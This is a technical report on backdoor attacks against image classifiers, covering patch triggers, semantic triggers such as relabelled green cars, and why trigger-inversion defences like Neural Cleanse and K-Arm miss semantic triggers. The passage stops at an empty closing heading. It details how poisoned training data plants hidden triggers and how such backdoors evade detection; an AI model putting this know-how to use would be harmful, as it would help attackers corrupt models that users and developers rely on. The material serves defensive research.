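# Why semantic triggers defeat trigger inversion and input purification in image classifiers

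## Backdoors, triggers and what makes a trigger semantic

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as car, frog or ship. The developer trains it on many correctly labelled images, using an optimisation procedure that adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs match the labels. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in the classifier. Whenever an image has a certain property, called the trigger, the classifier returns a label that the attacker chose in advance, called the target class. The classifier works normally on all other images, so a developer who measures accuracy on ordinary test images will see nothing wrong.

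According to *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), an attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, inserting malicious code or changing the network's weights directly. Poisoning requires the least access, because the attacker only needs to get some mislabelled images into a dataset that someone else will train on.

### Planting a backdoor with a patch

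The classic attack, BadNets, uses a small white square. The attacker takes some training images of various classes, pastes the square onto each, changes their labels to the target class (say, frog) and puts them back. Training then minimises a sum with two parts, which Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write out as

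$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i) \; + \; \sum_{j} \ell(\theta, x'_j, y_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\ell$ measures how far its output lies from the given label. The first sum runs over the clean images $x_i$ with their true labels $y_i$, the second over the poisoned images $x'_j$ with the target label $y_t$. The developer has a single pile of images and doesn't know that there is a second sum. The poisoned images show ships, dogs and trucks, and the square is the one thing they share, so a network that learns "square means frog" can bring the second sum close to zero at almost no cost to the first. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, credit BadNets with near-perfect success and essentially unchanged accuracy on clean images.

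Pasting the square is a function $F$ that takes any clean image $x$ and returns a triggered image $F(x)$. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) write the patch case as $F(x) = x \oplus t$, where the pattern $t$ is laid over $x$. Many researchers build such a function into their definitions. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) defines a trigger as a function from images to images, and *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), an early defence paper, uses a function that generates the trigger from a clean input.

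$F$ is useful to researchers and defenders as well as the attacker. A researcher can apply it to ten thousand clean test images to produce ten thousand triggered ones. A defender who suspects a backdoor can look for a single change to the input that sends many different kinds of images to the same label.

### Green cars

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, did without the square. Their setting was federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on private data and send only their model updates to a central server. They went through CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found 30 green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 cars in front of a vertically striped wall. A malicious participant then trained on 27 of the green cars under the label "bird" and submitted a scaled-up update that replaced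 the shared model. Accuracy on the backdoor task went to almost 100% at once and declined over the following rounds, as honest participants' updates overwrote the rule. (The attacker also added a little random noise to the poisoned images to help the model generalise. The noise was not the trigger.)

Later papers use frogs where the original uses birds. One of them, *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024), moves the attack from federated learning to plain data poisoning. The attacker finds the green cars in the training set and changes their labels to "frog", and the model is trained as usual. The rest of this report uses that version as its running example.

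Nothing in this attack corresponds to $F$, because the attacker never turned a car into a green car. The attacker only needs to test whether each picture shows a green car and relabel those that do. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov formalize this test as a predicate $Bd(x)$ that equals 1 if $x$ has the backdoor feature and 0 otherwise, and write $X^*$ for the set of images on which it equals 1. With a patch, $F$ creates the images in $X^*$, and they lie outside the set $X$ of ordinary images, whereas with a semantic trigger they are already a small part of $X$.

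Here, "no function" is shorthand for the slightly weaker claim that the attack depends on no single function defined on every image. $F$ does exist in the sense that image-editing software can repaint a car, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov allow the attacker to synthesise extra training images when the dataset holds too few. But the backdoor doesn't consist of any such edit. Countless different repaintings produce pictures of green cars, each changes different pixels depending on the car's position and the lighting, and none is defined for a picture of a ship.

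*C² Attack* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) automates the selection step. It scores every training image for how strongly it shows a concept, such as water, then relabels the top 1% without changing any pixels. The predicate is therefore a concept score above a threshold. In the paper's illustration, the model classifies a duck on water as a boat.

With a semantic trigger, the attacker can't trigger any image at will, because somebody has to photograph a green car. But the attacker doesn't need access to the image when the classifier runs, or even to be present. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe an attacker who wants cars' cameras to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. With a semantic backdoor, any billboard that carries the advertisement can act as the trigger without the attacker having to visit it.

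### Success rates, victims and sources

The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the classifier assigns to the target class. Abbasi and colleagues define it using a function that applies the trigger to a test image $x$. When the trigger is a green car, there is no function to apply, so the researcher needs photographs of green cars that were not used in training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had three, which they randomly rotated and cropped to make 1,000 test images. Those images show only three cars, so a success rate near 100% on them is weaker evidence than the same rate for a patch applied to a whole test set.

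The victim class is the class to which the misclassified images really belong, which is car in the example. A backdoor is source-specific if it works only on images of one or a few victim classes, and source-agnostic if it works on images of any class. An attacker can make a patch source-specific too. In one experiment in *Demon in the Variant* (2019), 2% of the training images were triggered images of one class with the false label, and a further 0.1% were "covering" images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The resulting classifier assigned the target label to 97% of triggered images from the source class, compared with 12.1% of those from other classes.

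With green cars, the attacker gets this effect with almost no extra work. Every relabelled image shows a car, while green frogs and green trucks stay in the training set under their proper labels and serve as the covering images. Green alone is therefore a poor predictor of the false label, and the network has to learn the combination of green and car. Not every semantic trigger is tied to one kind of object, though, since water can appear behind a duck, a ship or a dog.

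### Which triggers count as semantic

Researchers agree that the green car is a semantic trigger but disagree on how to define the term. Sun and colleagues give the strictest definition. They describe an attack as having a target label, a key (the trigger) and a procedure that produces the poisoned images. The attack is semantic if the key is a natural feature of the inputs and the procedure only selects images, without modifying them. Their examples include a digit 8 on a blue background labelled as a 3, a kangaroo on grass labelled as a face, and a hand sign photographed in poor light. The key can therefore be an attribute, an object's surroundings or the lighting of the whole scene.

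Researchers disagree about whether an object worn by the person in a photograph counts as a semantic trigger. Wenger and colleagues photographed volunteers with ordinary objects on their faces (sunglasses, a bandana, stickers) and used these as triggers for face recognition. They call such backdoors physical, as opposed to digital. The definition given by Sun and colleagues, read literally, covers sunglasses because nobody edits the photograph, but their own illustration lists spectacles under a separate heading, "physical backdoor". Bagdasaryan and colleagues counted a special hat or pair of glasses as semantic in 2018. Two years later, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead grouped physical triggers with pixel patterns, because the attacker has to change the scene at the time of the attack.

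The second grouping seems more useful for judging defences. Sunglasses come close to having an $F$ because anyone can put on the same pair, it sits in about the same place on every face, and it looks much the same each time. Wenger and colleagues found that a model poisoned with digitally pasted objects also reacted when people wore the real objects. The trigger in *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) is even closer to a patch, because the attacker uses an image-editing model to add black sunglasses to clean photographs. The content is natural and meaningful, but a function adds it, so the attack isn't semantic under the rule that no image may be modified.

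Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, start instead from the poisoned training set, which they write as $D \cup B$, where $D$ is the clean data and $B$ is a set of images of some foreign kind, all labelled with the target class. For example, the "stop" class of a traffic-sign classifier might also contain photographs of a particular building. The attacker picks images with little or no overlap with the real task so that the backdoor does not reduce accuracy on it. This formulation has no $F$ either, and they cite the green cars as an example. The green cars fit only loosely, however, because a green car is a rare but legitimate member of the car class, and the attack works by mislabelling it. The building belongs to none of the classifier's classes, so this kind of backdoor has no victim class, and a detector designed to identify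 both a victim and a target can find only the target.

Berta and colleagues add that physical triggers and composite triggers, which combine two particular objects in the same picture, could be considered special cases of semantic backdoors. Sun and colleagues exclude the composite attack from this category because its inventors had to manipulate the training images.

### Filters and warps

Another group of triggers is often called "semantic" with little justification. An attacker can apply an Instagram-style colour filter or a slight geometric warp to images and train the classifier to react to it. *FreeEagle* (2023), a paper on backdoor detection, distinguishes filters from patches on the usual grounds that a filter changes the pixels differently in each image, whereas a patch is the same everywhere. Filters are called feature-space triggers because their effect is more uniform in the network's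 internal activations than in the pixels. But the same paper puts "natural" triggers, such as sheep in a green meadow, in the same category as filters. Chen (2024) uses the word "semantic" in the title *An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature*, although the trigger there is a set of imperceptible changes that an encoder network makes to every poisoned image, not a visible object like a green car. Abbasi and colleagues do list semantic triggers and input transformations separately.

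A filter has an $F$ that is more complicated than pasting a square, but it is defined on every image, the attacker must apply it, and a defender can in principle search for it. Catching filters therefore shows that a defence can work without a fixed pixel pattern, but not that it can work without an $F$. Results on filters are little evidence that a defence handles semantic triggers such as green cars, which have no $F$.

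A defence that catches patches may miss green cars either because the trigger is natural content or because the backdoor is source-specific. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes most countermeasures as ineffective against source-specific backdoors in general. Telling the two causes apart would require comparing green cars with a patch that also works only on cars. Abad and colleagues found that most evaluations use simple, visible patches, so they don't come close to making this comparison.

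(The phrase "natural backdoor" is a trap of its own. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) it means a weakness that nobody planted, in a normally trained model, which some fixed transformation can exploit. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) it refers to everyday objects that already appear next to the main subject in collections such as ImageNet, so that relabelling alone makes them triggers. Only the latter sense has to do with semantic triggers.)

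### Where a defender can stand

A defender can inspect the finished model, check each image as it arrives, or clean the training set. For a semantic trigger, the most important factor is whether the defender ever has a triggered image to look at.

Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed work after training. A defender at that stage, who may have bought the model from a third party, typically has its weights and a small set of clean images. Sun and colleagues assume clean data amounting to 5% of the training set, but don't assume that any of it contains the trigger, because attackers choose rare features. The defender may never see a green car and must infer the rule from the network alone.

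A defender who checks incoming images sees the green car when somebody submits it. But it arrives as a single image among ordinary ones, with nothing marking it as a trigger, and the defender has little time to decide. Some methods for checking inputs need only the model's outputs, not its weights.

The person who controls the training set has all the poisoned images and their false labels, and can often experiment by training models on the data. In the running example, about thirty of the 50,000 images are green cars labelled as frogs. But it is hard to tell which images are poisoned. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) illustrates this with hats, which can serve as a trigger for "cat" in an ImageNet classifier. Nothing in the data distinguishes a hat that an attacker chose from any other feature that happens to correlate with a label. In federated learning, nobody can search the full training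 set for poisoned images, because the server never sees the participants' images.

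## How trigger inversion works and what it assumes

Because a patch backdoor has a function $F$, a defender who has never seen the trigger can reconstruct it from the finished model by optimisation. Researchers call this trigger inversion. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, ran competitions in which teams had to tell backdoored models from clean ones. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in these competitions, but say it requires a lot of computation.

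*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) introduced the method that most others build on. It describes a classifier as dividing the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. In a clean model, moving a picture of a ship into the frog region takes a large change to the picture. A patch backdoor creates a shortcut, because pasting the white square is enough to move any image in the ship, truck or dog regions into the frog region.

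Let $\delta_{\forall \to y}$ be the smallest change that makes the model assign every image to class $y$. If the target class is $y_t$ and its trigger $T$ has size $|T|$, Wang and colleagues expect that

$$\delta_{\forall \to y_t} \;\le\; |T| \;\ll\; \min_{y \ne y_t} \delta_{\forall \to y}$$

The left-hand inequality must hold because the smallest change that works can't be larger than a change we know works. The right-hand one is an empirical assumption that holds if attackers prefer small triggers, which are harder to notice, and if the other classes have no shortcuts of their own.

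### Searching for a pattern

Neural Cleanse estimates the smallest change for one class at a time. To test class $y$, the defender solves

$$\min_{m,\,t} \; \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot t),\; y\big) \;+\; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is an image from the defender's clean set $X$, $f$ is the classifier, and $\ell$ again measures how far the output lies from a given label. The pattern $t$ is an array of colours the same size as the image. The mask $m$ is a grid with one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the multiplications are pixel by pixel. A mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel, 1 replaces it with the pattern's pixel, and 0.3 gives a blend of 70% original and 30% pattern.

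The BadNets square fits this form exactly, with a white pattern and a mask that is 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere. Attackers had used only zeros and ones in the mask, but Wang and colleagues also allow values in between because gradient-based optimisation requires values that can change smoothly.

The loss term alone would have a useless solution, in which the mask is 1 everywhere and the pattern is a photograph of a frog, so the model correctly classifies every result as a frog. The penalty $\lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$ rules this out. $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its entries. For a mask of zeros and ones, the norm is the number of overwritten pixels, so a 4×4 square has a norm of 16, out of a possible 1,024 on a 32×32 image. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the size of the mask matters relative to the misclassification. Wang and colleagues adjust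 it during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images still end up in class $y$.

The defender doesn't know the target class, so the search has to run once for every class. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *TABOR* that an optimiser will find some solution for any label, even in a clean model. Finding a pattern that makes the model classify images as "truck" therefore doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor, so Neural Cleanse relies on the pattern's size.

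For the target class of a patch backdoor, the recovered mask is small because the optimiser can stop once it has found the patch. The mask's norm was 14.71 for a 16-pixel white square in a traffic-sign classifier, and only 171.11 for a 576-pixel square in a face recogniser. Wang and colleagues say the masks are smaller than the triggers because a network doesn't learn the trigger's exact shape and because the penalty on mask size removes pixels that the backdoor doesn't need.

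### The anomaly index

The defender now has one mask norm per class and must decide whether any of them is suspiciously low. Here is an invented example with ten classes, whose norms in ascending order are

9, 62, 68, 71, 74, 77, 80, 83, 88, 90.

The median is halfway between 74 and 77, which is 75.5. The next step is to take each norm's distance from the median, ignoring the sign. In the same order the distances are 66.5, 13.5, 7.5, 4.5, 1.5, 1.5, 4.5, 7.5, 12.5 and 14.5. Their median is 7.5, and this is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Multiplying it by the constant 1.4826 gives about 11.1. The anomaly index of a class with norm $n_y$ is then

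$$\frac{|\,n_y - \text{median}\,|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

For the class with norm 9, the index is 66.5 / 11.1, or about 6.0, well above the cut-off of 2. The class with norm 90 has an index of 1.3. It would not count as infected even if its index were higher, because Neural Cleanse flags only classes with unusually low norms.

The constant 1.4826 makes the scaled MAD match the standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. Wang and colleagues take an index above 2 to mean that the class has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. They acknowledge that mask norms can't be negative and aren't symmetrically distributed. The cut-off is therefore better understood as a working convention.

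Medians are useful here because one extreme value barely moves them. With the mean and standard deviation, the class with norm 9 would lie only 2.8 standard deviations below the mean, because the 9 lowers the mean and increases the standard deviation.

The example also shows how a backdoor can escape detection. In this model, any norm below about 53 counts as an outlier. If the target class had needed a mask of norm 55 instead of 9, the median and the MAD would have stayed the same, the index would have been about 1.8, and the defender would have passed the model as clean, however reliably the backdoor worked.

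### Four premises

For Neural Cleanse to flag the target class, four things have to be true.

1. A mask and a pattern can express the trigger. This premise enters through the expression $(1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot t$, which defines everything that the optimiser can try. It can put certain colours at certain pixels with a certain opacity, and it has to do the same to every photograph.
2. The trigger is small. This enters through the penalty $\lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$, which steers the search towards small masks. It also gives the bound $\delta_{\forall \to y_t} \le |T|$ its force, because a large $|T|$ would leave room for a large mask.
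3. One pattern works on all images, from every class. This enters through the sum over $X$. The images in $X$ come from every class other than $y$, they all share the same $m$ and $t$, and the 99% requirement lets the pattern fail on at most one image in a hundred.
4. Clean classes need clearly larger patterns. The formula for a single class doesn't contain this premise at all. It enters through the outlier test, where the median and the MAD have to describe clean classes with large and fairly similar norms. That in turn requires most classes to be clean, which Wang and colleagues state as an assumption.

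A trigger can satisfy some of these assumptions without the others. A white square is easy to write as a mask and a pattern, but it may work only on images of cars. A geometric warp can work on images of every class, but no fixed pattern reproduces it.

The largest trigger that inversion can detect depends on the clean classes. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white-square trigger in a traffic-sign model and found that the anomaly index fell below 2 once the square exceeded 14×14 pixels, or about 19% of the image. The limit was 18% of the image in a handwritten-digit model with ten classes and 39% in a face recogniser with 1,283 classes. They explain the difference by the norms of the clean classes' patterns. When there are more classes to override, sending every image to one clean label takes a larger pattern, so even a large trigger still stands out as comparatively small.

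They also planted separate backdoors for several classes of the same traffic-sign model. When more than 8 of the 43 classes were infected, the outlier test became unreliable, although the search had recovered the correct trigger for each infected class. The infected classes still had smaller trigger norms than the clean ones, but there were too many of them to count as outliers.

Most later inversion methods inherited both the mask-and-pattern form and rules of thumb such as a small trigger size, according to *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022), which instead searches in the network's internal activations. Four well-known successors changed other parts of the procedure.

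### Searching pair by pair

Wang and colleagues had already suggested a way to drop the requirement that the trigger work on every class. The defender runs a separate search for each pair of victim and target class, using only the victim's images as $X$. They tried this on only one model, a digit classifier, and it found the backdoor. But the method needs 90 searches for ten classes and 999,000 for a thousand.

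In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) aimed to reduce that computation by adapting the problem of a gambler deciding which of many slot machines to keep playing. K-Arm runs every candidate search for two short rounds, then repeatedly picks one to continue. Usually it picks the search whose mask is shrinking fastest or is already smallest, but with a probability of 30% it picks at random, so it can return to searches that started slowly. This matters because in samples of infected TrojAI models, the true target had the smallest mask after the opening rounds in only 60–70% of cases.

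K-Arm also skips classes that are unlikely to be the target. Poisoning tends to raise the target class's score even on clean images, so K-Arm drops classes that rarely score high on them. On a 1,000-class model, this left about 20 classes to search.

Trigger inversion can also find patterns that nobody planted. Pasting a dog's nose onto photographs of cats may make a clean model classify them as dogs, and a search for small patterns will find the nose. Shen and colleagues observed that when two classes resemble each other, such patterns work about equally well in both directions, whereas a planted backdoor from one class to another usually has no counterpart in reverse. K-Arm therefore also searches from the target class to the victim class, and flags the pair if the forward mask is much easier to shrink than the reverse one.

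In K-Arm's pairwise searches, a pattern only has to work on all images of one victim class, not on images of every class. K-Arm uses the same mask-and-pattern formula as before. It replaces the anomaly index with a fixed threshold on the mask norm (300 for the TrojAI models), but still assumes that clean pairs require larger masks than infected ones. Shen and colleagues explicitly leave filters and other large triggers out of scope.

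### Starting from neurons

Yao (2020), in *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems*, and Shen and colleagues both describe Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), another method from 2019. The defender feeds in clean images, raises the activation of one internal neuron at a time, and watches the output. If raising a neuron's activation consistently makes the model give different images the same label, that neuron may be part of the backdoor. The defender then optimises a pattern that strongly activates the suspicious neurons and pastes it onto clean images. If the model now gives these images the label associated with those neurons, ABS classifies the model as backdoored.

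ABS avoids a full search for every class or pair, and it can find source-specific backdoors. It tests directly whether the pattern works instead of comparing norms across classes. For patches, it keeps the mask, the pattern and the preference for small triggers. It also depends on the stimulation picking out the right neurons. In one TrojAI model, Shen and colleagues found that the neuron carrying the backdoor ranked 134th, far outside the ten they let ABS examine.

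The direct test can also mistake a natural class feature, such as a dog's nose, for a backdoor trigger. In one clean TrojAI model, a small pattern resembling the central symbol of one traffic sign could make the model classify a similar sign as that one, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported a backdoor.

### Narrowing the search

Guo and colleagues still searched every class but tried to exclude false triggers. They ran the basic search on one clean and one infected traffic-sign model and examined the incorrect triggers it returned. Some were very large or consisted of scattered pixels, and others covered the sign itself. Sometimes the search found the right trigger but surrounded it with irrelevant pixels.

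TABOR adds four penalties to the objective in response. One penalises large masks, as well as any colour left in the pattern outside the mask. Another penalises scattered masks by adding up the squared differences between neighbouring entries. The remaining two are

$$\lambda_5\, \ell\big(f((1-m)\cdot x),\, y_x\big) \;+\; \lambda_6\, \ell\big(f(m\cdot t),\, y\big)$$

where $y_x$ is the true class of $x$. The $\lambda_5$ term blanks out the area under the trigger and asks the model to recognise what remains, so a mask that hides the main object scores badly. The $\lambda_6$ term shows the model the pattern alone on an empty background and asks for class $y$. TABOR then scores each recovered trigger on its size, its compactness and how well it does on tests like these, and applies the MAD outlier test to the scores instead of to the plain norms.

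TABOR keeps all four premises and tightens some of them. Guo and colleagues consider only geometric shapes and common symbols in the corner of an image, because they argue that a trigger in the middle would cover something important. The $\lambda_6$ term rewards patterns that work with no object behind them, which is a stricter condition than working on every class.

### Changing pixels without a mask

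Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, attribute many bad results to the product $m \cdot t$ in the formula. The optimiser has to adjust both factors, and it often gets stuck in a local optimum. Typically it leaves hundreds of mask entries between 0 and 0.1. Each changes its pixel only slightly, but the pattern doesn't work without them.

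Their optimiser drops the mask and changes the pixels directly:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\Big(x + \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh b_p + 1)\cdot 255 \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh b_n + 1)\cdot 255\Big)$$

Each pixel value has one variable, $b_p$, for raising it and another, $b_n$, for lowering it, and "clip" keeps the result within the valid range. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends, so the increase and the decrease each level off near zero or near the maximum. A penalty on the total change pushes most of these changes towards zero. With a single tanh per pixel value, "no change" would lie on the steep middle of the curve, where the search is unlikely to settle.

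The new optimiser finds much smaller patterns. To make a CIFAR-10 model classify planes as dogs, Neural Cleanse changed 725 pixels and succeeded on 66% of images, while the new optimiser changed 39 and succeeded on 83%. But that model had no backdoor. A better optimiser shrinks the patterns for clean classes too, so it helps detection only if the pattern for the backdoor's target class shrinks more.

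The new optimiser flagged four published models that used a warp as the trigger, giving them anomaly indices between 2.25 and 3.15. Neural Cleanse gave the same models 1.03 to 1.74, all below the cut-off. Tao and colleagues suggest that the models had learned low-level features of the warped images, such as curly lines, which a small pattern can imitate. Inversion therefore only needs to find a change that activates the same backdoor, even if that change isn't the attacker's trigger. The change must still be fixed, work across the defender's images, and be smaller than the patterns found for clean classes.

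### Results on patches

Wang and colleagues originally tested Neural Cleanse on six infected classifiers. They planted a white square covering roughly 1% of the image in four of them, and the other two were face recognisers that another team had infected with triggers covering 7%. Neural Cleanse detected all six, giving each an anomaly index above 3, while all the matching clean models stayed below 2. In two of the infected models it also flagged uninfected classes, 23 in one and 1 in the other. It still detected the backdoors when the white square was replaced with randomly coloured pixels or, in the traffic-sign model, with triangles and checkerboards.

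Guo and colleagues, by contrast, reported that Neural Cleanse almost completely fails when a patch's size, shape and position vary. Shen and colleagues made a larger comparison, using 3,231 models from the first four TrojAI rounds. Each model was either clean or infected, with solid-coloured polygons as triggers. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen infected model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 0.5.

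| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.73 | too slow | too slow | too slow |
| ABS | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| TABOR | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| K-Arm (best version) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Neural Cleanse was thus useful in round 1, but it separated backdoored from clean models far less well than in its original tests, and from round 2 onwards it needed more than 30,000 seconds per model. ABS and TABOR did little better than chance in the later rounds. K-Arm's developers ran this comparison and tuned K-Arm on some of the round 2 models. But K-Arm also scored 0.90 or 0.91 in every round on TrojAI's hidden test models, which the organisers ran on their own server and which included filter triggers as well as polygons. ABS did better in a smaller test, where it classified all the ImageNet models correctly.

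Shen and colleagues attribute many of the other methods' errors to small natural patterns in clean classes. Checking both directions raised K-Arm's score by 0.10 to 0.13 in rounds 2 to 4. Replacing its optimiser with the one from Tao and colleagues added another 2 percentage points of accuracy on a set of 300 TrojAI models. Some patches still went undetected because, in about a tenth of the infected models that Shen and colleagues sampled, the true target class never had the smallest mask, however long the search ran.

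## Why a semantic trigger breaks those assumptions

Suppose a defender runs Neural Cleanse on the classifier that labels green cars as frogs. For the class "frog", the search looks for one mask and one pattern that make the model label almost all of the defender's clean photographs as frogs. None of those photographs shows a green car, so the search can use the backdoor only if it finds a pattern that makes other cars look green to the network.

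### One pattern for every car

A pixel near the middle of the picture can fall on the door of a red car in one photograph, with red, green and blue values of (200, 30, 30), and on a white car in another, with values of (230, 230, 230). Repainting both cars the same green would change both pixels to about (30, 160, 30).

Neural Cleanse turns a photograph $x$ into $(1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot t$. For two photographs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the pattern $t$ cancels out of the difference between the results:

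$$\big[(1-m)\cdot x_1 + m\cdot t\big] - \big[(1-m)\cdot x_2 + m\cdot t\big] = (1-m)\cdot(x_1 - x_2)$$

At each pixel, the blend multiplies the difference between two photographs by $1-m$. Giving the red car and the white car the same paint therefore takes a mask value near 1, which overwrites the pixel. But the same pixel shows a window in a third photograph and the road in a fourth, and leaving those unchanged takes a value near 0, so one mask can't do both. A mask with values near 1 over a large area covers the car with a flat green shape, and the model may no longer recognise a car there.

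The optimiser from Tao and colleagues drops the mask and adds the same change to every photograph. This doesn't help, because the same change produces different colours on different doors. Subtracting 170 from the red value and adding 130 to the green value turns the red door green (30, 160, 30) but the white door turquoise (60, 255, 230).

A fixed pattern can still roughly imitate the trigger, for example with a translucent green tint over the middle of the picture. The tint would colour many cars and their surroundings, and that might be enough to activate the backdoor.

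### The cost of a green tint

A green square of 20×20 pixels at half opacity has a mask norm of 200, while the clean classes in the invented ten-class example needed norms of only 62 to 90. Because the search penalizes larger mask norms, it would drop the tint and return an ordinary frog-like pattern with a norm of, say, 70. The backdoor would still be in the model, but the search would not recover its trigger.

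The bound $\delta_{\forall \to y_t} \le |T|$ no longer guarantees a small norm either, because a green car has no fixed pattern $T$. If we count the painted area instead, a car that fills a 32×32 image may have several hundred green pixels. In the ten-class digit model, Neural Cleanse already failed to detect white squares that covered more than 18% of the image, which would be about 184 pixels at this size.

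Sun and colleagues also conjecture that Neural Cleanse fails on semantic backdoors because the triggers are large. Size can't be the whole explanation, because some semantic triggers, such as a racing stripe or a smile, take up few pixels. Like the green paint, these small triggers occupy different pixels from one photograph to the next.

### A rule that applies only to cars

Neural Cleanse would reject even a small green pattern if the network has learned "green car means frog" instead of "green means frog". It searches for a pattern that makes the network classify images from all the other classes as frogs. If those nine classes are equally common in the defender's set, cars make up about 11% of the images. A pattern that works only on cars therefore succeeds about 11% of the time, but the search requires more than 99%.

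A defender avoids this obstacle by searching one pair of source and target classes at a time, as K-Arm does, because the search from car to frog uses only photographs of cars. The obstacle also doesn't arise for triggers such as water, which aren't tied to one class.

### The anomaly index without a small norm

In the invented example, the target class of a patch backdoor had a norm of 9 and an anomaly index of 6.0. Now replace the 9 with 70, the cost of an ordinary frog-like pattern. In ascending order the norms are

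62, 68, 70, 71, 74, 77, 80, 83, 88, 90.

The median is still 75.5. The distances from it, in the same order, are 13.5, 7.5, 5.5, 4.5, 1.5, 1.5, 4.5, 7.5, 12.5 and 14.5, and their median is 6.5. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives about 9.6. The target class has an index of 5.5 / 9.6, or about 0.6, and two clean classes have smaller norms than it does. The highest index is 1.5, for the class with norm 90, so no class exceeds 2 and the defender accepts the model as clean.

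The outlier test can also point at the wrong class. Suppose the class with norm 62 has a small natural pattern that lowers its norm to 50. The median and the scaled MAD stay the same, and that class gets an index of 2.6. The defender correctly concludes that the model has a backdoor, but looks for it in a class that has none.

Small natural patterns that act as triggers are common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports 315 natural backdoors in 56 models that nobody had poisoned, 40 of them image classifiers. The researchers counted a transformation as a backdoor only if it was no larger than the trigger of a comparable planted attack. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch of about 22×22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, sent 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single label. The planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6% of the image. In each of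 20 clean CIFAR-10 models, the researchers found a patch that worked on at least 75% of test images.

Neural Cleanse found 24 of the 315, ABS found 53, and the optimiser from Tao and colleagues found 65. All three found only patches, but the 315 also included filter-like changes and other types that these methods don't search for.

The same researchers trace natural backdoors mainly to the training data. They built patterns on three CIFAR-10 models and tested them on five others with different architectures. Most of the patterns still worked on more than 70% of images, so a defender can't avoid the problem just by choosing another architecture.

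Natural patterns also cause false alarms in the search for planted patches, as the TrojAI comparison showed. But a planted patch often has a norm small enough to stand out anyway. A semantic trigger may not produce a small norm, in which case any outliers the test finds come from natural patterns.

### Objects worn on the face

Wenger and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on triggers that people wore. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, against different backgrounds. The volunteers wore no trigger in 535 photographs and one of seven objects in the other 2,670: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, white tape, a bandana, clip-on earrings, or one of two temporary tattoos (one outlined, one filled in).

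The researchers then took pretrained face-recognition networks and retrained the last layers to recognise the ten volunteers. A quarter of the training images showed the chosen trigger and carried the target label. The researchers repeated the training with each volunteer as the target. On one of the three networks, the attack succeeded 98–100% of the time with six of the objects. It succeeded only 69% of the time with the earrings, because the network relied mostly on the centre of the face, and the researchers left the earrings out of the tests of defences.

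| Trigger | Backdoored models that Neural Cleanse flagged |
|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% |
| White tape | 30% |
| Sunglasses | 10% |
| Bandana | 0% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% |
| Tattoo, filled-in | 0% |

There are ten possible targets, so each rate was probably calculated from ten models, and the difference between the sunglasses and bandana rates may come from a single model.

Every volunteer wore every object, and the attacker poisoned photographs of every volunteer. The backdoor therefore worked on every class, so a backdoor limited to one class can't explain why the defenses failed. The remaining explanations are the size of the objects and the variation in their pixels.

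Size seems to explain part of the result. Neural Cleanse flagged the small, brightly coloured dot stickers most often and almost always missed the sunglasses and the bandana, the two biggest objects. But size doesn't explain why it missed the tattoos every time, since Wenger and colleagues describe them as similar in size to the earrings. A solid dot may be easier to imitate with a fixed pattern than a drawing whose lines shift and bend as the head turns, but the experiment doesn't test this. A test would need a pasted patch with the same area as the tattoo, on the same faces and in the same network.

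If fixed patterns already fail to capture sunglasses, they should do no better on paint that covers cars of every shape.

### Smiles and filters

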